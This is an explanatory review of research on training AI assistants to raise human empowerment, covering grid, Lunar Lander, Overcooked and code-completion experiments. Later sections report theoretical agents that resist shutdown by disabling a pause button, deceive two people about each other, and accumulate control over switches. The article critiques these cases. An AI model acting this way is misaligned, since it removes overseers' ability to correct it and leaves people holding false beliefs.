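In the strike example, if the analyst puts all the groups into the same formula with equal weight, $P$ falls by only about 0.01 bits when the strike becomes useless. This is because ten workers form 1,023 groups, most of which had little power to begin with. Reporting the collective power of the whole workforce separately would show the loss of 1 bit clearly, but someone has to decide in advance which groups should get their own figure.

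The number of groups also doubles with every additional person, so thirty people form more than a billion groups. And the analyst needs a model of how a group would behave. The figure of 1 bit assumes that the workers can talk to and trust one another, and can strike on the same day. If they organise through AI agents that filter or delay their messages, they could lose the ability to strike together while the employer still depends on their work.

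## Training assistants to raise a person's empowerment

In most research on assistance, the assistant watches a person, infers their goal and works towards it. This fails when people act erratically or want something the designers never listed. Researchers can instead train the assistant to raise the person's empowerment, the capacity of the channel from their actions to later outcomes. The aim is to make it easier for the person to get whatever they turn out to want, while leaving the choice of outcome to them. Channel capacity is too slow to compute in most realistic settings, so researchers have trained assistants on substitutes for it.

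### Three heuristics in place of Asimov's laws

The robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm". In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing each law with a form of empowerment that the robot tries to keep high. This approach doesn't depend on human language or conventions.

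| Asimov's law | Aim of the heuristic | What the robot keeps high |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people | Protect the human partner | The person's own empowerment |
| Obey orders | Respond to the person's actions | Transfer empowerment from the person to the robot |
| Protect yourself | Self-preservation | The robot's own empowerment |

The first heuristic covers much of what Asimov meant by harm, because injury reduces what a person can do and death ends it. It also discourages overprotection, because a person locked in a padded room is safe but has little empowerment. The second heuristic is weaker than obedience, since a robot that did the opposite of every order would also be responding to the person. Salge and Polani published the proposal as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article and describe its scenarios as proofs of principle.

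### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the first heuristic into a training method and, to their knowledge, were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Their assistant learns by trial and error from the reward

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's estimated empowerment.

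In the first test, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks. In 100 trials with random goals, they compared the empowerment assistant with one that infers the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

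| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

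When goal inference failed, the assistant had pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, giving no further clues, until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An assistant that raised empowerment would have moved the block away. But when the assistant had two candidate goals and one was right, goal inference got the person out of the centre in about half as many steps as raising empowerment did.

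Counting futures this way was too slow for training with people, so Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the final states in ten random simulated runs. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, while channel capacity measures how many outcomes a person can reliably choose between. For example, someone who can reach only two spots 20 metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100, while someone who can reach any of sixteen spots one metre apart has 4 bits but a variance of only about 21. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is low and equal everywhere. In the grid test, the assistant using variance still achieved success rates of 99% and 100%, though it took more steps than with the original count.

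Du and colleagues then used the variance bonus in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A program called the copilot can change the player's commands. It is rewarded for landing at the site but isn't given the site's location. The researchers trained one copilot with the bonus and one without. With a simulated pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. With a pilot that often repeated its previous command, the bonus made almost no difference.

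Twenty people then attempted 50 landings with each copilot. They succeeded 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with that copilot too, averaging 4.7 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after a correction for asking several questions.

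Participants said the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. The variance describes what the craft can do while the person and the copilot steer it together, so the bonus can rise even as the person's share of the control falls.

### Variety of outcomes as a substitute for control

To estimate empowerment, Du and colleagues' assistant needs a simulator in which to try out the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by observation alone. Their helper raises the "choice" of another agent, called the leader, which they define in three ways:

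- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader might reach within $n$ steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Unlike channel capacity, all three depend on the leader's actual policy. Entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the outcome under that policy if the world is deterministic, but exceeds it if the world is noisy, because entropic choice counts random variation as choice.

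Immediate choice is the easiest to compute but the furthest from channel capacity. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=2$ chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. They pick the better option 88% of the time, so their immediate choice is 0.53 bits. If a helper spoils the better option so that both are worth 0, the person picks at random and their immediate choice rises to 1 bit. A helper trained only to raise immediate choice therefore has an incentive to leave people with no option better than the others.

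That problem did not appear in the experiments, where the leader usually had more immediate choice when it was doing well. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner that moved at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained a helper to increase the leader's immediate choice, and the leader did about as well as with a helper that shared the leader's reward for eating apples.

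In a game of tag, helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the first group got feedback on the leader's choice at every step, while the leader's reward changed mostly when a pursuer caught it. If so, the result shows that choice is easier to learn from, not that it describes the leader's interests better than the leader's own reward. No people took part in these experiments.

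### Learning how much the person's actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, returned to mutual information. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, the version calculated for the way people actually behave:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. A higher $\gamma$ makes that time later on average.

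The method estimates this quantity by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to pick the true match from a set of candidates. One network sees the current state and both players' actions, and learns to pick out the later state that really followed. A second network does the same without seeing the person's action. If the first does better, the person's action contained information about the future. The difference between the two networks' scores estimates

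$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)},$$

and the assistant receives this as its reward. For example, if learning that the tenant turned the dial up raises the probability of a warm room from 0.5 to 1, the logarithm to base 2 is 1 bit. The method needs no simulator and no list of goals, but the assistant has to be able to observe the person's actions.

Unlike variance or entropic choice, effective empowerment does not count random noise as control. But it depends on the person's habits, so the assistant has no incentive to repair a broken dial if the tenant turns it up every evening.

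Myers and colleagues tested the method on harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid, with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, it performed about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With more, it did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the human's part. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

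| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, both older methods did worse than the random assistant. An assistant trained on a poor substitute for a person's empowerment can therefore hinder that person more than one that acts at random.

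Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. Let $J$ be the average reward that a Boltzmann-rational person achieves over many possible reward functions. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for $J$. The theorem assumes that every state remains reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. The second assumption excludes cases such as the toggle board, where the person doesn't care about the switches. An average over all possible rewards can also rise while one person's real goal becomes harder to reach.

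### How ordinary text becomes a training signal

Earlier tests of empowerment used grids and games, where a program can list the actions and states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but write too much. The programmer accepts a long block and then has to spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop at the next real decision.

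They reason that a programmer typing predictable text has little influence over the program at that moment, since anyone could have guessed what came next. If the assistant writes this text, the programmer reaches the next decision sooner.

To turn this into training data, their method takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. The text before the cut, $\ell_{1:n}$, is what the assistant sees. A language model $\hat\pi$ then calculates how probable the rest of the program is, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability is still above a threshold:

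$$i^*=\max\big\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\big\}.$$

The assistant then learns to reproduce exactly those $i^*$ tokens and stop. With $\eta=0.32$, the value used in the simulations, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The running product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.33 after five, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

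Training requires no human ratings of suggestions and no simulated user. The model that calculates the probabilities is given only the code, not the description of the problem. With the description, it might assign a high probability to the whole solution, and the assistant would learn to write all of it.

The link to empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token is the information it gives about the future text $\ell^+$, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

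$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n})\;\le\;H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Ellis and colleagues estimate the right-hand side from the one token that actually appears in the text, an estimate they call a rough approximation. Predictable text must therefore have low effective empowerment if the language model predicts programmers well.

The inequality does not show that unpredictable text matters. In Ellis and colleagues' model, the state is the program text, which always keeps the tokens that the programmer has typed. If the future text includes those tokens, the two sides of the inequality are equal. A choice between two equally likely variable names then counts for 1 bit, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms, which is the same problem as with the shades of grey.

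The training also doesn't measure whether anyone's empowerment has increased. It selects stretches of text by their probability and teaches the assistant to copy them. It is the furthest from channel capacity of the methods described here, but the only one that needs nothing except text.

### Results with simulated programmers

The training set contained 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, each with one solution attempted by a language model. Ellis and colleagues then tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of similar problems. A larger language model played the programmer. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens.

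The researchers compared each assistant with untrained versions, some with a limit on suggestion length, and with versions trained to continue the text for a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved, next to the best result from these alternatives.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Trained with the new method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
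| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method did best in every row, although the difference in the fifth could be due to chance. The 192% average improvement in the paper's abstract is over a fine-tuned baseline. The improvement over the best alternative in each row ranges from 10% to 151%.

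A high acceptance rate did not guarantee success. With the 70B programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had the highest acceptance rates, but the new method solved more problems. Ellis and colleagues therefore also report a score that counts only correct programs and discounts them for effort:

$$0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}\,+\,0.5\times\text{tokens written}}.$$

A correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.86. The new method had the highest average score in all six rows.

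Two features of the design limit what can be concluded about people from these results. The model that played the programmer had also written the training solutions, so the assistant had learned from the same simulated programmer it later helped. The comparison also leaves out a programmer working alone, so it can't show whether any of the assistants was better than no help.

### Results with eighteen people

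In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes without an assistant and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B, but one was trained with the new method, while the other was not and had a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16.

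| | New method | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

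The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value for enjoyment is 0.015, which corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Participants accepted suggestions at a 31% higher rate with the new method, but they saw fewer of them, so each participant accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant.

This is reasonable evidence that the programmers preferred an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. It is weaker evidence for training on empowerment, because any method that produced shorter, less frequent suggestions might have had the same effect. The simulations included assistants trained on short continuations, but the human study didn't. Including them would have helped separate these explanations. The published results also omit how many participants solved their problem with each assistant.

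### Goals that require giving up options

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment will try to keep them out of a tunnel, even if the place they want to reach is inside it, because they have less empowerment where they can move only forwards or backwards. The same problem arises in Lunar Lander, because the craft can go anywhere while it hovers but not once it has landed. When Du and colleagues set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

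They don't claim that empowerment is always the best objective, and they propose combining it with goal inference in future work. In the game, they added empowerment to the reward for landing at a low weight of 0.001. This worked, but the copilot already had a rough idea of what the player wanted from the landing reward. An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals has nothing to weigh against the options that person loses.

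Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children. They describe this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

Preventing a family from having a child lowers their empowerment at the moment of decision, because having a child is itself an option. But the assistant adds up empowerment over time, and the family may have fewer options in later years if they have a child. Suppose they can choose among eight holidays a year without a child and four with one. In the year of the decision, they have 12 possible outcomes (3.58 bits) if the assistant doesn't interfere and eight (3 bits) if it prevents them from having a child. In each later year, they have 3 bits without a child and 2 bits with one.

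An assistant that counts only the first year leaves the family alone. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the total is 30 bits if the assistant interferes and about 21.6 bits if the family has the child. In this example, interfering gives the higher total whenever the discount factor is above about 0.37. A longer horizon gives the assistant a stronger incentive to keep open options that the family would rather use up.

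### Why a short horizon is not a remedy

Franzmeyer and colleagues found the opposite problem in a small grid where the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. When the helper calculated the leader's choice over one step but gave weight to the leader's choice well into the future, it blocked the entrance. It kept clear when it calculated choice over twelve steps. A likely explanation is that a dead end offers few moves at any given moment, but within twelve steps the leader can go in and come out again, so entering reduces its choice very little.

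Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method on this grid and on another where the helper had to hold a door open. Across horizons of one to twelve steps, the helper held the door open only at two to five steps and left the dead end clear only at one and two, so only a two-step horizon worked in both grids. They suspect this is because the method partly counts the helper's own options.

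Myers and colleagues compared an assistant that considered only the person's current effective empowerment with one that also considered later steps, using a discount factor of 0.9. The short-sighted assistant did much worse.

A long horizon helps when people can reverse their decisions and causes hoarding when they can't. People make both kinds of decision, so no single horizon will suit every decision. The researchers could also see which settings worked in these experiments because they knew what the leader wanted, but a designer who doesn't know people's goals can't check settings this way.

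### Having options and being well served

People don't always want more control. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person, and either might be appropriate. If the person can say where they are going, an assistant that acts on that request will usually be faster. Raising empowerment makes most sense when a wrong guess about the person's goal would be harmful and the person can do the rest themselves.

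Outside code editors, training on predictability could also remove options that people rarely use but still need. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could infer when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. Suppose a shopkeeper renews a contract with the same wholesaler in 95% of years. By the threshold used in the simulations, that is predictable enough for an assistant to renew the contract automatically.

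The shopkeeper's decision has 0.29 bits of effective empowerment, but its channel capacity is 1 bit. If the shopkeeper can't cancel the renewal, the assistant removes that whole bit, and the shopkeeper can't leave even in the one year in twenty when they would have. In the coding study, people kept this control because they could reject or delete any suggestion.

User satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether an assistant has preserved someone's power. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that people gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. So the fact that 14 of 18 programmers preferred the new method doesn't show that it gave them more power. None of these studies measured participants' empowerment with and without the assistant.

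### Several people or several assistants

Nearly all these results involve one assistant paired with one person or with a program standing in for a person. This includes both human studies and Myers and colleagues' experiments. Only Franzmeyer and colleagues went beyond this pairing, and only in simulation.

In the test with two consumers, one helper distributed three kinds of resource, and each consumer wanted two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper distributed resources at random. This fell to 8% when the helper learned from their actual preferences, and to between 7% and 8% when it learned to increase their choices. The results varied so much between runs that the small differences among the trained helpers mean little.

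All three helpers in the game of tag worked for the same leader. The pursuers earned their reward by catching the leader, so the helpers made them less successful by protecting the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not report how the helpers affected the pursuers' choice. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* later measured such losses for bystanders.

Myers and colleagues assume there is only one human and note that this is equivalent to maximising the empowerment of everyone except the assistant. In a system with many AI agents, "everyone" would include the other agents, so an assistant could earn its reward by increasing their influence instead of any person's. The designer can instead name one individual to empower, but Myers and colleagues warn that it would be just as easy to reverse the sign of the reward and train an agent to reduce a political opponent's empowerment.

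## An AI objective built on the long-term power of many people

An assistant trained to empower one person has no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Heitzig and Potham instead propose an AI agent that raises aggregate human power $P$, which covers everyone on a list and gives the most weight to those with the least power. But $P$ describes a single moment, so an agent that raised only $P$ might give people more options today by leaving them fewer next year. Heitzig and Potham therefore extend $P$ over time and uncertainty into a long-term quantity, $L$.

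### From present power to L

Whatever the agent does, a course of events follows, with a value of $P$ at every moment. The formula turns each value into a cost, adds up the costs, and averages over everything that might happen:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

With $\eta=1$, each extra bit of $P$ halves the penalty for that time step. If one person keeps 2 bits of power forever and $\gamma_r=0.9$, the penalty at every step is 1/4, the discounted total is 2.5, and $L$ is about −1.32 (with $\rho=1$). $L$ is only useful for comparing courses of action, so a negative value doesn't mean that the person has lost anything.

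$L$ inherits the person's discount factor $\gamma_h$, the reliability exponent $\zeta$ and the inequality parameter $\xi$ from the measures it is built on. It adds three parameters, and the rule for choosing actions adds a fourth.

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value on the agent |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_r$ | gives more weight to people's power in the distant future |
| $\eta$ | works harder to avoid periods when people have little power |
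| $\rho$ | avoids gambling with people's power |
| $\beta_r$ | chooses the highest-scoring action more consistently |

Even at $\rho=1$, the agent is cautious. Suppose it can take a gamble that gives one person either 4 bits of power or 0 for a single step, with equal probability. The average is 2 bits, but the agent values the gamble the same as a certain 0.91 bits at $\rho=1$ and a certain 0.50 bits at $\rho=2$. At $\rho=1$, it would refuse any gamble with more than a 25% chance of reducing someone's power from 2 bits to 0, however large the possible gain.

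This caution is a choice. The axioms for combining uncertain futures also allow agents that are neutral towards such gambles or seek them out, and Heitzig and Potham exclude these because they want the agent to reduce uncertainty. Setting $\rho=1$ has a practical advantage too, since only then can the agent calculate $L$ one step at a time:

$$2^{-L(s)}=2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big].$$

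Because every moment adds a penalty, the formula gives shorter futures a higher score. If events end at once with a person at 0 bits, the total penalty is 1. If the person instead keeps 1 bit for ever, the total is 5 (at $\gamma_r=0.9$), so the agent would prefer the abrupt end. This is the same fault that makes $P$ favour smaller populations. The modeller can fix it by letting the final state repeat for ever, which raises the penalty for the abrupt end to 10. Heitzig and Potham do this in their example of a destroyed robot, but their general definition stops counting at the final state.

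### Preferring higher L only softly

An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would exploit any error in its model or in the measure. Heitzig and Potham therefore use a Boltzmann rule, the same kind of rule that they use to model people's mistakes:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\;\propto\;2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)},\qquad Q_r(s,a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big].$$

With $\beta_r=5$, the agent is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher. A delay lowers all the scores equally and leaves these probability ratios unchanged, so the agent has as much reason to avoid disempowering people in the far future as it does to avoid disempowering them tomorrow.

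They describe choosing $\beta_r$ as a trade-off between two risks. If it is low, the agent often takes actions that are disempowering by its own measure. If it is high, the agent is more likely to take actions that only seem empowering, because the model is wrong or because $L$ misses some aspect of power.

Softness gives little protection against large errors. If a mistake in the model makes a harmful action look three bits better than a harmless one, the agent is still about 33,000 times as likely to take the harmful one at $\beta_r=5$. Softness also adds a risk, which Heitzig and Potham illustrate in the 2025 version with a switch that destroys the world. A soft maximiser flips this switch with some small probability whenever it can. They suggest that the agent could plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, so that it stays away from such switches, and then act with a higher $\beta_r$.

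### Algorithms and an experiment

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham give two ways to compute the agent's policy. One is backward induction, which gives an exact answer in a small game without loops. It starts from the final states and works back, deriving at each state how a person would pursue each possible goal, then the agent's policy, and then how often the person would succeed given that policy.

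In larger games, the agent learns by trial and error inside a model of the world, in two phases. It first learns how each person would pursue each goal, assuming that people expect the agent to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. It then keeps these predictions of human behaviour fixed while it learns both how often people would attain their goals and which of its own actions raise their power. Because each of these affects the other, Heitzig and Potham are less sure that the second phase will converge. The first phase is also difficult because, in a game with loops, even one person with two actions can have three self-consistent patterns of behaviour. This can happen because someone who expects to do badly tries less hard and then does badly.

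The method was tested in a small grid world where a locked door separates a simulated person from a goal square. The robot isn't given the goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

This shows that the learning method can work. It doesn't test most of what is new about $L$, because there was only one person and so no power to share fairly. It also doesn't compare $L$ with another objective, and assistants that maximise some version of empowerment had already learned to clear paths for people. The 2026 version contains no experiments and leaves them to a companion paper.

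### Menus and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham prove four predictions for simplified situations. The first is that the agent will limit the number of options it offers. Suppose it chooses the size $k$ of a menu, each option fulfils a different goal, and a Boltzmann-rational person then picks one. Power is highest at

$$k^*\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1},$$

where $\beta_h$ is the person's consistency. For $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$, that is about 19 options.

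Even with the menu limited to 19 options, this person picks the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for a menu of five. The formula implies that with $\zeta=2$, the best menu always leaves a fairly consistent person choosing wrongly almost half the time. For people to succeed four times in five, a designer would need to set $\zeta$ to about 5.

The second prediction is that the agent will sometimes ask for confirmation. A person wants either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$. The agent commits itself to act only after $k$ identical orders in a row, and starts again if they differ. The person's capability for either task is

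$$\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}.$$

With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and an error rate of 10%, the figures are:

| Orders required | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

The best rule requires two orders in total, so the agent asks back once. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham got three orders from the same numbers because they did not discount the final, successful round.

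The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the person's present power. If the agent also values the person's later power, it has a further reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person can still choose while it waits. Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent will obey eventually, because the person would not have that capability if the agent never carried out the choice.

These results give the agent's most likely choice, which may still have a low probability. An agent with $\beta_r=5$ that could require between one and four orders would require exactly two only 31% of the time, and would act on the first order 14% of the time. If confirmation matters for safety, programming it in would be more reliable.

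### Binding commitments

The third result is that the agent commits in advance to what it will do, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Suppose the agent can do task A or task B, a person wants one of them, and $\zeta=2$. If the agent just does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it offers a button for each task but doesn't label them, the person has −1 bit in the 2025 model, as with the boiler agent that never promised to obey the dial. If it labels the buttons and can't go back on the labels, a fully rational person has 1 bit.

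The general proof assumes one perfectly rational person and an agent that fully maximises $L$ and can commit to a complete policy. It also assumes that the person considers possible any action the agent hasn't ruled out. Under these assumptions, committing at the start to the policy the agent would have followed anyway is at least as good as making any other commitment or none.

The prediction can reverse when people are less rational. The agent scores higher by offering the labelled buttons than by doing A unasked only if the person presses the right button more than 71% of the time. For someone less reliable, the agent scores higher by choosing a task itself, which is hard to call empowering. If the agent's model is wrong, a complete commitment can also lock in the mistake, and people will be better off if the agent can still change its policy.

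### Allowing a pause but not destruction

The fourth result concerns shutdown. A robot helps a person, who can attain $y$ goals while it is active and only $x$ when it isn't. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds one goal to the person's total. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ at each step and to destroy it with probability $q$. (The proposition calls $x$ and $y$ bits, but the proof uses them as numbers of goals.)

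Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because destruction would take away its help permanently. It disables the pause button too if it expects frequent pauses or if its help makes a large difference. With $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, their formulas make the pause button worth enabling when

$$\gamma_r\,p\Big(\frac{1}{x+1}-\frac{1}{y+1}\Big)<\frac1y-\frac{1}{y+1}.$$

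For $y=100$ and $\gamma_r=0.99$, this gives the following limits.

| Goals the person can attain without the robot | The robot disables the pause button if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

So the more people depend on the robot, the less readily it lets them pause it. The calculation also treats the pause as a new choice at every step, which makes pauses short. If they lasted twenty steps on average, the limit in the first row would drop to about 0.6%. In the more reassuring 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham found that for $p=q=1\%$ the robot would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal without it. Under the 2026 formulas, it would disable them if the person could attain fewer than about 49 goals without it.

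The larger problem is that the robot judges its own usefulness. People most need to stop a robot when it is doing harm without recognising it. Because it doesn't recognise the harm, it still calculates that $y$ is larger than $x$ and disables the button. An attempt to pause it gives it no reason to reconsider, since it holds no beliefs about people's actual goals. An agent that was trying to learn what people want could treat the attempt as evidence that something was wrong.

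### Predictions without a general proof

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize several other behaviours. They expect the agent to follow social norms, because most people plan on others doing so. If everyone expects traffic to keep right, a robot that drives on the left causes collisions, and the people involved lose power.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the agent to divide resources equally in most cases. In the 2025 version, they show that it splits a budget evenly between two people if each extra unit gives a person as many bits as the previous unit, or fewer. But if $m$ units of money give a person $m^2$ bits and there is one unit to share, the agent gives the whole unit to one person, despite its aversion to inequality.

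In another 2025 example, about self-harm, the agent can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a possible goal, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For someone with 100 attainable goals and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the agent hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to this strictness for a coma, but the calculation depends only on the number of goals that remain afterwards. The agent would therefore be similarly strict about any irreversible decision that left a person with a single goal, even if the person had thought the decision through.

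### Raising power by deceiving people

Heitzig and Potham themselves constructed a case in which the agent gains by misleading people. Two people each have one goal and decide whether to cooperate. The table shows their chances of reaching their goals.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
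| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each of the two people does better by cooperating if the other won't, and by not cooperating if the other will. If both have correct beliefs about each other, exactly one of them cooperates. An agent that can decide what each believes about the other will falsely convince both that the other won't cooperate, so that both do.

With $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$, the deception raises $P$ from −3.32 to −1.83. With $\beta_r=5$ and $\eta=\rho=1$, the agent is about 176 times as likely to deceive them as to give them either pair of correct beliefs. The deception also disadvantages the person who would otherwise have been certain to succeed.

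Heitzig and Potham reply that manipulation, refusing a pause and redistributing power all happen only when they increase aggregate human power as measured by $L$, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply relies on $L$ measuring everything that matters about power. Many people would say that someone whose choices depend on a planted falsehood has lost power, however likely they are to achieve their goals.

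They also propose fixing this with a penalty on the difference between what people believe about one another and what the agent predicts they will do. The penalty would discourage this particular lie, but the designer has to set its weight, and unless it is unlimited, a large enough gain in power could outweigh it. It also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, not about the agent or the state of the world. In practice, the agent may be able to reach the same result honestly by helping the two people make an enforceable agreement to cooperate.

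### An agent that gains more power than the people it helps

The agent may also accumulate power that nobody intended it to have. In a 2025 example, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each controlling some aspect of the world. In every box, fewer than half the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does, although the person's power has risen at every step. The robot will also use the switches it kept if the next box opens only after it has flipped them.

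Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem, since the robot's gains go along with the person's. Bales's distinction between power-to and power-over partly supports them, because nobody has lost anything yet. But the person now depends on the robot continuing to behave well.

The proposed fix is to make the agent plan for its own failure. Its model would include a small chance at each step that the agent stops working, and another that the agent becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power. In that model, any power the agent holds is a potential danger to people, and so is their dependence on it.

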